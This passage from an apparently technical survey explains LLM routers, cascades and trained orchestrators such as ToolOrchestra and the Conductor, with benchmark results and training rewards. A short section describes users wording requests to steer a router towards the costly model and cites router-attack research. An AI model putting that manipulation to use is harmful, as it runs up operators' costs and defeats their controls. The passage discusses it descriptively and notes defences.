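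In the bank example, a cascade would run the cheap model on all 1,000 messages. If it then passed 200 to the strong model, the total would be $5.00, against $4.80 for a router that sent the same 200 directly to the strong model. When the price gap between the models is this large, trying the cheap one first adds little to the cost. The greater drawback is the delay, because customers with difficult questions wait for two models and a check.

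A cascade doesn't always need a separate scorer. Ong and colleagues describe AutoMix, in which the small model checks its own answer before the system decides whether to call a larger one. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* describes BEST-Route, which uses both a router and a scorer. The router estimates a query's difficulty, then chooses between a larger model and several attempts by a small one, from which the scorer picks the best.

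### How well routers do in tests

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, tested 12 routers on 8,400 questions in 44 subject categories, based on the Dewey system that libraries use. To measure difficulty, they ran 42 models on every question. A question counts as hard if at most four models got it right and easy if at least 20 did. This is a selection of the results:

| Router | Accuracy, all questions | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
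|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with its built-in router) | 74.0% | $14.02 | 95.1% | 27.5% |
| Azure model router | 68.1% | $0.54 | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Not Diamond | 68.0% | $9.34 | 92.5% | 15.1% |
| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | $0.15 | 95.9% | 7.1% |
| RouteLLM | 47.0% | $0.27 | 79.8% | 2.0% |

Not Diamond, a commercial service, cost about 60 times as much as the academic router MIRT-BERT and was 1.1 points more accurate. But each router had its own list of models, so the scores depend on which models were available as well as how well the router chose among them. RouteLLM, for example, could choose only between GPT-4o and the old Mixtral 8x7B.

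*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers using a common set of models and the same test questions from ten datasets. Two-model routers and cascades chose between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, while others could choose from 13 large models.

| System | Average accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | $6.93 |
| GPT-5 alone (best single model) | 66.0% | $125.60 |
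| Hybrid LLM | 57.6% | $18.65 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59.15 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111.26 |
| Avengers-Pro, cheaper setting | 66.2% | $87.34 |
| Avengers-Pro, more accurate setting | 68.6% | $123.62 |
| Perfect router | 85.7% | $23.04 |

Avengers-Pro, a version of Avengers that also considers price, matched GPT-5 for about 30% less. RouteLLM was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 and about 11% cheaper. We calculate that a random mix of GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B would score about 56.8% at Hybrid LLM's cost and 60.2% at FrugalGPT's, so Hybrid LLM did slightly better than the random mix and FrugalGPT slightly worse.

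No router came near the perfect router's 85.7%. In a separate part of the test, with 20 small models, the best single model scored 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and the perfect router 91.6%. Sending each whole dataset to its best model would have scored 73.1%. This is close to the best router's score, and Li and colleagues suggest that routers mostly learn to recognise the subject, such as maths or code, rather than which model will get a particular question right.

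Lucky guesses account for part of the gap to the perfect router, however. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the best small model got 59.3% right and the perfect router 97.0%. But if 20 models all picked an option at random, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, and the perfect router would be scored as correct each time. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calls this kind of bias the optimizer's curse and argues that standard estimates of the perfect router need correcting for it.

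The random mix is harder to beat now that cheap models are so good. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues at the AI company Fastino Labs published results for six commercial routers in 14 settings. They compared each router with a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and the stronger Claude Opus 5 at the same cost, using 800 questions that included maths, coding and office tasks. No router beat the mix. The routers fell short by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, though for one router the gap was within the margin of error.

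This is largely due to the pair of models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so a router could add little. Wang and colleagues also calculated the best possible results for a router given each question's difficulty. With two well-chosen models, its results were within 1 point of those with a longer list of models.

### Difficulty is hard to see in the first message

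A short message can be hard to answer and a long one easy. Wang and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between the difficulty of a question and the strength of the model that a commercial router chose. They blame the usual scoring method as well as the routers. A standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows why. It gives the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty d as:

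σ(θ − d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a weak model has ability 0 and a strong one has ability 2. Their chances of answering correctly are 95% and 99% on an easy question (d = −3), 27% and 73% on a medium one (d = 1), and 1% and 5% on a very hard one (d = 5). The strong model's advantage is 46 percentage points on the medium question but only 4 on each of the others, so a router that maximises accuracy for its budget should send it the medium questions and leave even the hardest ones to the weak model.

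This method also rewards routers for using the strong model on questions it can answer briefly and therefore cheaply. When Wang and colleagues sent the 20% of questions with the shortest answers to the strong model, accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than when they sent the hardest 20%, at 1.5% of the cost.

They propose charging every answer at the model's average cost, and giving routers credit for sending hard questions to the strong model even when that model fails. They accept that the second change is a judgement about what users want, and make it optional. A company that pays for correct answers might reasonably reject that change. They also built a two-model router that does respond to difficulty, but it was no more accurate than the random mix.

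A router may also learn to judge difficulty by a poor substitute. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes a router that relied mainly on the length of the request. It picked the right model size for 78.7% of familiar requests but only 39.2% of medical exam questions. It sent 621 hard questions to the smallest model and made the opposite mistake once.

One possible fix is to train on requests like those the router will receive, as Ong and colleagues did. But in Wang and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar types of question, ten times as much training data did not help their predictor tell harder questions from easier ones of the same type. They think the request itself may not contain enough information.

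*Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) predicts a maths problem's difficulty from the internal calculations that a 32-billion-parameter model makes while reading it, rather than from the text alone. It reports similar results with an 8-billion-parameter model. Where a delay is acceptable, a cascade avoids having to predict difficulty by waiting for one model's answer before deciding whether to use another.

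Conversations make routing harder still, because a chat may start with a greeting and turn into a tax question ten messages later. The system could choose a model again at each message, but if it switches, the new model has to read the whole conversation without the discount for recently processed input.

### Routers drift towards one model

Many routers send almost every request to the same model. *LLMRank* (2025) reports that many methods learn to pick the model that performs best at a given cost, whatever the request. Lu and colleagues found that most routers cost about as much as always using their strongest model and were about as accurate. One router, NIRT-BERT, cost 378% as much as its strongest model for the same accuracy.

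The scores also hint that some routers sent every question to a single model. NIRT-BERT scored 62.0%, the same as GLM-4-Plus, one of the models it could choose. MIRT-BERT's 66.9% matches DeepSeek's chat model, and RouteLLM's 47.0% matches Mixtral. The matching scores don't prove this, but we would expect them if it were true. RouteLLM in particular seems to have sent almost nothing to GPT-4o, which scored 66.4% alone.

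A router can therefore drift towards a weak model as well as a strong one. The router in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* learned from data in which the smallest model was the right choice 79.3% of the time, so it could do well in training by always choosing that model. When the researchers gave the rarer choices equal weight, the router began to pick larger models sometimes.

An operator can catch this drift by checking how many requests go to each model and comparing the router with a random mix and with its best single model. Lu and colleagues found two routers, CARROT and the vLLM Semantic Router, that passed a version of this test. Both cost roughly 35% less than their best model and lost less than 2% in accuracy.

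### New models make routers out of date

A router trained to choose between two particular models may be wrong as soon as a better or cheaper one appears, which can happen within months. Wang and colleagues chose 20 models in early June 2026 and had to add six in mid-August, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which became half of their best pair.

Ong and colleagues found that their routers could handle some changes of models without retraining. They used the routers to choose between Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, and then between two sizes of Llama 3.1. To close 80% of the gap between the two models, the best router needed to send about half as many requests to the stronger one as a random mix did. But both pairs still consisted of a strong model and a weaker one, and a new cheap model nearly as good as the strong one would change the problem.

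Some newer routers predict what skills a request needs instead of which model should answer it. In *HyDRA* (2026), a small model scores how much each request needs four skills: reasoning, writing code, debugging and using tools. The system then picks the cheapest model whose listed skills are sufficient. The operator can add a model by listing its skills, without retraining the router.

HyDRA runs in GitHub Copilot's chat in the code editor VS Code. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, it came within 0.3 points of always using the strong model and cost 54.1% less. This is a good result, but always using the strong model is an easier baseline to beat than a random mix of models.

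A similar approach describes each model by its performance on a fixed set of sample requests. The operator runs a new model on the samples, and the router can then compare it with the others. *The Capability Frontier* describes UniRoute, a system that works this way.

### Users can influence the choice

A router is usually small and reacts to the wording of a request, so a user who learns what it responds to can word a simple request so that it goes to the expensive model. The user might want a better answer than they paid for, or want to run up the operator's bill. Researchers now study this problem, and *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) cites studies such as "Rerouting LLM Routers" and "Life-cycle routing vulnerabilities of LLM router".

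Rewording a question can change which model a router chooses, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the router. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 420 questions with new phrasing, synonyms or typing errors, while keeping the meaning, and checked whether each router still chose the same model. Commercial routers and several academic ones often chose a different one. The researchers partly blame BERT, which is sensitive to small changes in wording, and suggest cleaning up requests before they reach the router.

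Cleaning up requests may help with typing errors, but it is less likely to stop someone deliberately testing the router. The operator can limit the damage in simpler ways, such as capping each user's expensive answers or charging users for the model that answered. A cascade is harder to influence through the request alone because its decision also depends on the cheap model's answer, although the user's wording affects that answer too.

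## How is a small model trained to direct larger ones?

An orchestrator makes a series of choices for each request, while a router makes only one. Developers rarely have correct examples of these series to train on, because the best series depends on which models are available, how much they cost and where they fail. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each attempt.

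In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Su, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong used this method to train Orchestrator-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It can call search engines, a program that runs code, and other language models, including GPT-5.

### Untrained orchestrators have favourites

Training seems necessary because models don't reliably use their helpers well when simply told to. Su and colleagues tested this on 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. They gave two models access to the same four language models and told them to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed the work to GPT-5 in 73% of cases. GPT-5 chose itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases.

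The researchers distinguish between a bias towards calling the strongest model regardless of cost and self-enhancement bias, which is a tendency to favour models from one's own family. Llama 3.3 70B showed the second bias in the main tests, where on average 4.8 of its 11.7 calls per task went to another copy of itself.

Such habits can make a strong model less accurate. GPT-5 answered 35.1% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly with only search and code tools, but 21.2% when it could also call other language models. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-5's tendency to hand work to GPT-5-mini, which it called 5.6 times per task.

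Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI found similar problems in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*. They had GPT-5 direct a pool of seven models, including itself, on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. It scored 50.9% with all seven models and 67.4% with only the three strongest. One of its mistakes was to give the final check to a weaker model, which often broke the required answer format.

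Prompted orchestrators sometimes do well, however. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro directing the three strongest models scored 87.6%, against 87.5% for the small orchestrator that Nielsen and colleagues had trained. The trained model's clearest advantage was on LiveCodeBench, where it scored 83.9%, against 70.3% for Gemini.

### The ToolOrchestra loop

Orchestrator-8B started as Qwen3-8B. It works in turns, and each turn has three parts:

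1. Reasoning: the model reviews what it knows and what it still needs.
2. Tool call: it names one tool and fills in the inputs.
3. Observation: a program runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation, where the model reads it at the start of the next turn.

Suppose a user asks which of two bridges opened first and how much longer it is than the other. In the first turn, the model might search the web and find both opening dates but only one length. In the second, it could look for the missing length in a local document collection. It could then use the code tool to subtract one length from the other, and answer the user. If a later result contradicts an earlier one, the model can change its plan. The loop runs for at most 50 turns.

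The model calls other language models the same way it calls a search engine. Every tool appears in one list with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. In the tests, this list included GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, a coding model and two maths models. It also included web search, local search, a code tool and functions for particular jobs, such as looking up a flight's status.

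A developer may not know how to describe a language model's strengths, so Su and colleagues automated the descriptions too. They ran each model on ten training tasks and had another language model write a description from the results. The description of Qwen3-32B lists strength in mathematics and biology, weakness with exact chemical names, and occasional mistakes in function call inputs.

### One score for accuracy, money, time and taste

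After each attempt at a task, the training program records the outcome, cost and latency. The outcome is 1 if the attempt solved the task and 0 otherwise. For questions with a reference answer, GPT-5 judges whether the attempt's answer matches it, so a name or date can be written in different ways. The cost and latency rewards are the money spent and the time taken, each with a minus sign. The program also counts how often the attempt used each tool, because users may prefer some tools to others.

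Cents and minutes can't be added together, so the program first rescales each measure across the attempts:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The best attempt on each measure gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The program then multiplies each rescaled value by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the user cares about that measure, and adds the results. An attempt that fails the task gets 0, even if it was cheap.

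In an invented example with four attempts at one task, the user gives accuracy a weight of 1, cost 0.4 and speed 0.5, and has no favourite tools.

| Attempt | Solved | Cost | Time | Rescaled cost | Rescaled time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 12 cents | 6 min | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| B | Yes | 42 cents | 10 min | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| C | Yes | 22 cents | 22 min | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
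| D | No | 2 cents | 2 min | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

If every attempt had solved the task, the program would ignore the outcome and compare the attempts only on cost, speed and preferences. On easy tasks, the model therefore mainly learns to be economical.

The weights also let one model serve users with different preferences. In one training example, an employee has confidential data and a server with spare capacity, and wants to avoid outside services. The weights are 1 for local search and two open models that could run on that server, and 0 for everything else. A weight on a tool rewards each extra use of it, so it could encourage needless calls.

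### How GRPO uses the scores

Su and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, the method mentioned earlier that compares several attempts at one task. It gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the example, the mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.63, which gives advantages of 1.02 for attempt A, 0.39 for B, 0.24 for C and −1.66 for D. Training changes the small model's parameters so that text like attempt A becomes more likely and text like D less likely. The larger models it calls stay the same.

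Comparing attempts within a group adjusts for difficulty. If only correctness counted and one attempt in eight succeeded, that attempt would have an advantage of 2.65. If seven in eight succeeded, each success would have an advantage of 0.38. A success on a hard task therefore changes the model more than a success on an easy one.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move in one step. Let r be the probability of an attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. Training maximises the average of:

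min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a good attempt that has become 50% more likely counts as if it were only 20% more likely, so the model gains nothing by making it even more likely. This keeps the model from learning too much from one lucky attempt.

Su and colleagues ran eight attempts per task on 16 graphics processors. They discarded attempts with badly formatted tool calls or no valid answer. They also discarded groups of attempts whose rewards were nearly identical, because the model could learn little from them.

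### Made-up customers and changing prices

Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose answers a program can check. Su and colleagues combined a public collection of questions with their own set, ToolScale, which has 4,063 tasks in ten fields, including finance, medicine and railways.

A language model generated almost everything in ToolScale. For each field, it wrote a database and functions for reading and changing it. It then proposed things a customer might want, turned them into specific tasks and listed the function calls that would solve each one. Another model made the tasks harder, for example by adding conditions. The researchers removed tasks if the listed solution caused an error, if language models failed them eight times in a row, or if they could be solved without doing anything.

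Suppose a cinema customer wants to move two tickets to a later showing and asks what the change will cost. An attempt passes only if it changes the same database entries as the listed solution, leaves the database in the same final state, and tells the customer the price difference.

Su and colleagues also gave each training task a random selection of the tools and varied the prices. A model that always saw the same tools at the same prices could memorise that GPT-5 is the best choice for chemistry. When both change, it has to read the tool descriptions and prices.

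### What the training added

Su and colleagues tested the model on Humanity's Last Exam, FRAMES and τ²-Bench. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. In τ²-Bench, the model has to help a customer of an airline, shop or telephone company by using the company's functions. These are selected results, with cost and time averaged over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

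| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools | 23.4% | 66.3% | – | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, basic tools and other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, basic tools and other models | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
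| Qwen3-8B, basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B, basic tools and other models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The last three rows show separately what the larger models and the training each contributed. Letting the small model call larger ones raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam from 4.7% to 30.6% without any training. Training then added 6.5 points on that benchmark, 7.4 on FRAMES and 7.9 on τ²-Bench, so most of the accuracy came from the larger models.

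Training had a larger effect on cost, which fell by two thirds, from 27.6 to 9.2 cents. After training, Orchestrator-8B called GPT-5 an average of 1.6 times per task instead of six, and divided the rest of its work among GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B and the search and code tools. It also made fewer calls in total, 8.2 per task instead of 12.

The model also followed users' preferences better than the others. On Humanity's Last Exam, it got 46.7 on a score that combines success with the requested preferences, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.1, got 40.2. But this score has nearly the same components as the training reward, so a model trained on that reward has an advantage.

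### How far the claim holds

According to the paper's abstract, Orchestrator-8B outperforms GPT-5 and is 2.5 times more efficient. The *ToolOrchestra* summary on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, presents the efficiency figure as a cost saving, but NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* project page presents it as speed. In the table above, the orchestrator is about 2.4 times faster and 3.3 times cheaper than GPT-5 with basic tools.

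The accuracy comparison covers only the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, leaving out the 10–14% that need an image. It is still fair, because both systems answered the same questions. However, the lead is only 2 points, and the results don't include margins of error.

OpenAI reported a score of 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, but Su and colleagues got 77.7% when they tried to reproduce it, a gap they attributed to differences in implementation. Orchestrator-8B scored 80.2%, between the two. Its cost advantage over GPT-5 is clearer, at 10.3 cents per task against 31.3.

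To test how the orchestrator copes when the available models change, Su and colleagues replaced the language models with ones it had not seen in training, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. Its score fell from 37.1% to 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 80.2% to 48.8% on τ²-Bench, while the cost rose to 34.8 cents. It was still the best of the seven orchestrators tested. Claude Opus 4.1, acting as the orchestrator, came second on the exam with 17.8%, about half its score with the original set of models.

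Every orchestrator got worse, so the main reason is probably that the new set lacked GPT-5. The trained model had learned to manage unfamiliar helpers better than its rivals had, but it could not make up for weaker ones. A user with access to GPT-5 would have done better using it with only basic tools, at 35.1% for 30.2 cents.

Changing the prices did not cause this problem. Orchestrator-8B scored 36.9% on the exam at a cost of 7.5 cents when given the prices of a provider not used in training. NVIDIA says the team has not tried orchestrators above 8 billion parameters or tested the model on writing code or using websites.

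### The Conductor plans the whole workflow first

The trained model in the study by Nielsen and colleagues is the Conductor, which has 7 billion parameters and is based on Qwen2.5. It writes a complete workflow of up to five steps before any other model starts. Its output consists of three lists of equal length:

- the number of the worker for each step
- the subtask, which is the instruction that this worker will receive
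- the access list, which sets whether the worker can see the results of earlier steps

In one published example, a ticket costs $20. Susan buys four with a 25% discount, Pam buys five with a 30% discount, and the user asks how much more Pam pays. The Conductor wrote this workflow:

| Step | Worker | Subtask | Access to earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 1 | Calculate the cost of Susan's four tickets | None |
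| 2 | Model 2 | Calculate the cost of Pam's five tickets | None |
| 3 | Model 3 | Find the difference | All |

The first two workers should get $60 and $70, and the third should then answer $10. The first two steps don't depend on each other, so a system could run them at the same time. Three models are more than this question needs, and for an easy reading question the Conductor used just one.

The workers have numbers instead of names so that the Conductor cannot rely on prior information about GPT-5 or Claude and has to learn by trial what each worker is good at. On LiveCodeBench, it learned to have Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 plan the solution and GPT-5 write the final code. Early in training it had tried GPT-5 as the planner, which worked much less well.

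### A reward of 0, 0.5 or 1

The Conductor's reward is simpler than ToolOrchestra's. A workflow gets 0 if the program can't read the three lists, 0.5 if it can read them but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right.

The half point for a readable workflow helps the model learn to write usable workflows before it has learned to write good ones. It has no effect once every workflow in a group is readable, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.5 and 1 then produce the same advantages as 0 and 1.

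Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. In each of 200 rounds, it wrote 64 workflows for each of four questions, or 51,200 in total. At about three steps per workflow, the average in the tests, that would be roughly 150,000 calls to the workers. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took only two graphics processors, so the calls to commercial models may have been a large part of the cost.

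The reward includes no penalty for cost, but the Conductor still used fewer steps than the limit. It took one or two steps for most factual questions and three or four for many programming problems.

### How much better is the Conductor than its workers?

Nielsen and colleagues compared the Conductor with the best results they could find or produce for each of its workers, with no tight limits on reasoning. These are the three strongest workers:

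| Accuracy (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 96.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 91.4 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | 36.7 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 46.5 | 67.2 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 74.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| BigCodeBench (practical coding) | 37.2 | 37.5 | 32.8 | 37.9 |
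| GPQA Diamond (science) | 77.7 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 87.5 |
| Average | 65.7 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 77.3 |

The Conductor was the most accurate on all seven benchmarks, but some of the gaps are small. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the Conductor's 2.5-point lead there amounts to less than one question. A user who sent each benchmark to its best single model would average 75.8%. About 1 point of the Conductor's 2.5-point average lead over GPT-5 could come from choosing the right model for each kind of question, and the other 1.5 points from combining models.

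The Conductor's lead was much larger when the researchers limited each worker to short answers and minimal reasoning. On the four kinds of task used in training, the Conductor averaged 72.4%, compared with 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best worker under these limits. Allowing Gemini to write five times as much raised its average to 67.6%, and asking it to revise its answers up to five times gave 64.2%, so the Conductor's advantage did not come only from using more text.

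The researchers also compared it with other ways of combining the same workers:

| System | How it works | Average accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor | Writes a workflow for each question | 72.4% | 2.4 cents |
| Mixture-of-Agents | All workers answer and one merges the answers | 62.1% | 4.9 cents |
| MasRouter | Picks models and a ready-made way to combine them | 56.9% | 1.3 cents |
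| RouterDC | Picks one model | 52.4% | 0.6 cents |

Nielsen and colleagues write that only RouterDC was cheaper than the Conductor, but MasRouter was also cheaper in their figures. Mixture-of-Agents scored below GPT-5 alone on LiveCodeBench because wrong answers from the weaker models misled the model that merged them. An orchestrator can avoid this by leaving the weaker models out.

### Do the written instructions matter?

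To test whether the Conductor does more than a router that only chooses models, Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that chose the workers and their access but told every worker simply to solve the user's question. Its accuracy fell by less than 1 point on MATH500, MMLU and RLPR, but by 5.7 points on LiveCodeBench, from 64.3% to 58.6%. They suggest that long programming problems with many requirements benefit more from precise instructions.

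A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to pick the same workers as the larger one but wrote worse instructions. In one case, the user wanted only the final answer to a maths problem. The small Conductor passed this request on to the first worker, so the next worker, which was meant to check the solution, had no reasoning to examine.

The choice of models matters too. Replacing every worker with GPT-5 left accuracy unchanged on AIME 2025, where GPT-5 is the strongest worker, but lowered it from 87.5% to 82.6% on GPQA Diamond and from 37.9% to 33.5% on BigCodeBench.

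The Conductor's prompt contains four sample workflows. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 54.9% without them, 58.3% with samples from the same kinds of task as the training questions, and 64.3% with samples from other kinds of task. The researchers think the model tends to copy strategies from familiar samples and explores more when the samples are unfamiliar.

### Calling itself

In an extended version, the Conductor can also act as one of its own workers. After the first workflow finishes, it receives its earlier plan and the final answer. It can accept the answer by returning three empty lists, or write a new workflow to check or correct it. A fixed limit on calls prevents an endless loop.

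Nielsen and colleagues added this ability with 20 further rounds of training on 350 questions. With the workers limited to short answers, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 40.0% on BigCodeBench and from 81.3% to 82.3% on GPQA Diamond. It did not change on AIME 2025. On BigCodeBench, GPT-5 did worse than expected, and the Conductor shifted work to Claude and Gemini in its second attempt. The gains are modest for a method that can use nearly twice as many calls.

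The Conductor sometimes handed over its role entirely, prompting a stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, to divide up the problem and instruct the other workers. A small orchestrator can thus learn when a larger one should lead. Sakana AI has since built a commercial system, Fugu-Ultra, on the Conductor.

### Which decision earned the reward?

ToolOrchestra gives one reward for each attempt, which can last up to 50 turns, and the Conductor gives one for each whole workflow. If a workflow has four good steps and one bad instruction that ruins the answer, GRPO makes all five steps less likely. These errors tend to average out over thousands of attempts, but learning is slow. Working out which steps caused a result is known as the credit assignment problem, and two systems from 2026 tackle it by changing one decision at a time.

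In *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator sets an intermediate goal (a milestone), plans the steps to reach it, assigns them to workers and reads the results before setting the next milestone. This approach lies between the Conductor, which plans everything in advance, and ToolOrchestra, which decides after every call.

One of their test questions is about a portrait in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It asks which of the clergymen who consecrated the sitter as a bishop never became pope. The three milestones were to identify the sitter, Cardinal Fernando Niño de Guevara, then find the three men who consecrated him, then check which of them became pope. The orchestrator gave seven of the nine steps to the cheaper worker and kept the stronger one for two checks. The steps that checked whether the first two men became pope could run at the same time.

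To judge a decision during training, the program goes back to that point in an attempt, keeps everything before it, has the orchestrator decide again, and runs the rest of the task from there. Since the alternatives share the same history, a difference in their results is better evidence of the decision's effect. The program starts with two complete attempts per task and can branch off up to 16 more.

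Each decision gets three rewards: for success, for low cost compared with the alternatives, and for being correctly formatted and possible to run. The success reward is the probability that a decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision that failed every time in the same number of attempts. It therefore reflects how strong the evidence is that a decision is useful, as well as how often it works. One success in one attempt gives 0.83, and four in four give more than 0.99, although both have a success rate of 100%. Two successes in four attempts give 0.92, more than one in one, despite the lower success rate.

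The 7-billion-parameter orchestrator learned with workers of the same size. The "stronger" and "weaker" workers were both Qwen2.5-7B, with different limits on how much text they could handle. The better evidence that the orchestrator can direct a larger model comes from tests with GPT-5-mini as the worker. In these tests, it beat eleven other methods on all seven benchmarks, leading the next best by 0.7 to 3.8 points. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 26.2%, compared with 24.1% for the next best system and 14.7% for GPT-5-mini alone.

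Liu, Luo and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 7-billion-parameter workers. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the workers' output per task in thousands of tokens, weighted by price.

| Version | Maths | Household and shopping tasks | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3% (6.2) | 66.5% (3.3) | 14.2% (10.4) |
| Without milestones | 46.3% (8.5) | 60.7% (6.1) | 10.3% (13.2) |
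| Ordinary separate attempts, no branching | 48.8% (7.8) | 62.3% (4.4) | 10.0% (11.8) |
| Without the cost reward | 50.6% (11.3) | 65.1% (5.7) | 13.5% (12.9) |

Milestones mattered most for maths and for household and shopping tasks, and were about as important as branching for research questions. Removing the cost reward had little effect on accuracy, but the workers wrote 82% more on maths. Without the format reward, only 60.4% of plans could run, compared with 95.4% with it. The token counts leave out the workers' input and everything the orchestrator reads and writes, so the true savings may be different.

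In *COLLATOR*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator to direct workers of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The orchestrator writes the whole workflow in advance and gives each worker a duty, a size (small, medium or large) and a list of the earlier results it will receive.

After running a workflow, the training program changes one of these entries and runs the workflow again. It may remove a link to an earlier result, replace a specific duty with a general one, or choose a smaller worker. If a small worker does the job as well as a medium one, the workflow with the small worker earns a higher reward. The program then adjusts the probabilities of only the changed words, for example making "small" more likely and "medium" less likely at that point. It combines this signal with ordinary GRPO on the whole workflow.

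The orchestrator first learned the format from 500 workflows written by a 32-billion-parameter model. This table shows what each stage added, with the weighted number of tokens used by the workers in brackets:

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K (school maths) | AQuA (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample workflows only | 72.9% (1,951) | 81.7% (1,564) | 79.5% (1,422) |
| Plus GRPO | 83.1% (2,543) | 93.4% (3,743) | 85.4% (3,013) |
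| Plus changing one entry at a time | 84.3% (2,148) | 94.3% (3,362) | 86.2% (2,056) |

GRPO accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. Changing one entry at a time added about 1 point (two more correct answers on AQuA's 254 questions), but it also cut the workers' tokens by 10% to 32%. Choosing the size of each worker reduced token use even more. When every worker had 14 billion parameters, AQuA needed about twice as many tokens and accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

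Across six benchmarks, COLLATOR averaged 90.7%. The best competing system, a fixed arrangement of workers, averaged 88.5%, and a single model that answered several times and took the most common answer averaged 86.8%. The benchmarks consist mostly of short questions that good models already answer well, so an orchestrator had little room to help.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Doubling the weight of the one-entry signal, from 0.05 to 0.10, lowered accuracy on MMLU from 84.3% to 78.4%. Doubling the reward for saving tokens lowered it to 72.2%.

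The extra runs increased the number of tokens used in training by 21.6%, or about 1.6 million. The finished system used about 150 fewer tokens per task, so it would take roughly 10,000 tasks to save as many tokens as the extra training used. A busy customer service department might handle that many in a few days, but a small office might not reach that number in a year.

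## Do commercial routers and orchestrators deliver what they promise?

Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind the Conductor, began selling orchestrators under the name Fugu in 2026. One of them grew out of TRINITY, a research system whose guiding model is much smaller than the Conductor's.

### TRINITY: a guide that writes nothing

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to direct seven larger ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The system uses the small model's internal state instead of having it write instructions.

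A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that represents the token in its context. Normally it uses these numbers to predict the next word. In TRINITY, an added layer called a head turns one hidden state into ten scores, seven for the available models and three for the roles the chosen model can play. The head has about 10,000 parameters, one for each pairing of a number in the hidden state with a score.

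The roles are:

- a thinker, which plans the work or criticises what the other models have done so far
- a worker, which carries out the next part of the task
- a verifier, which accepts the answer or asks for a revision

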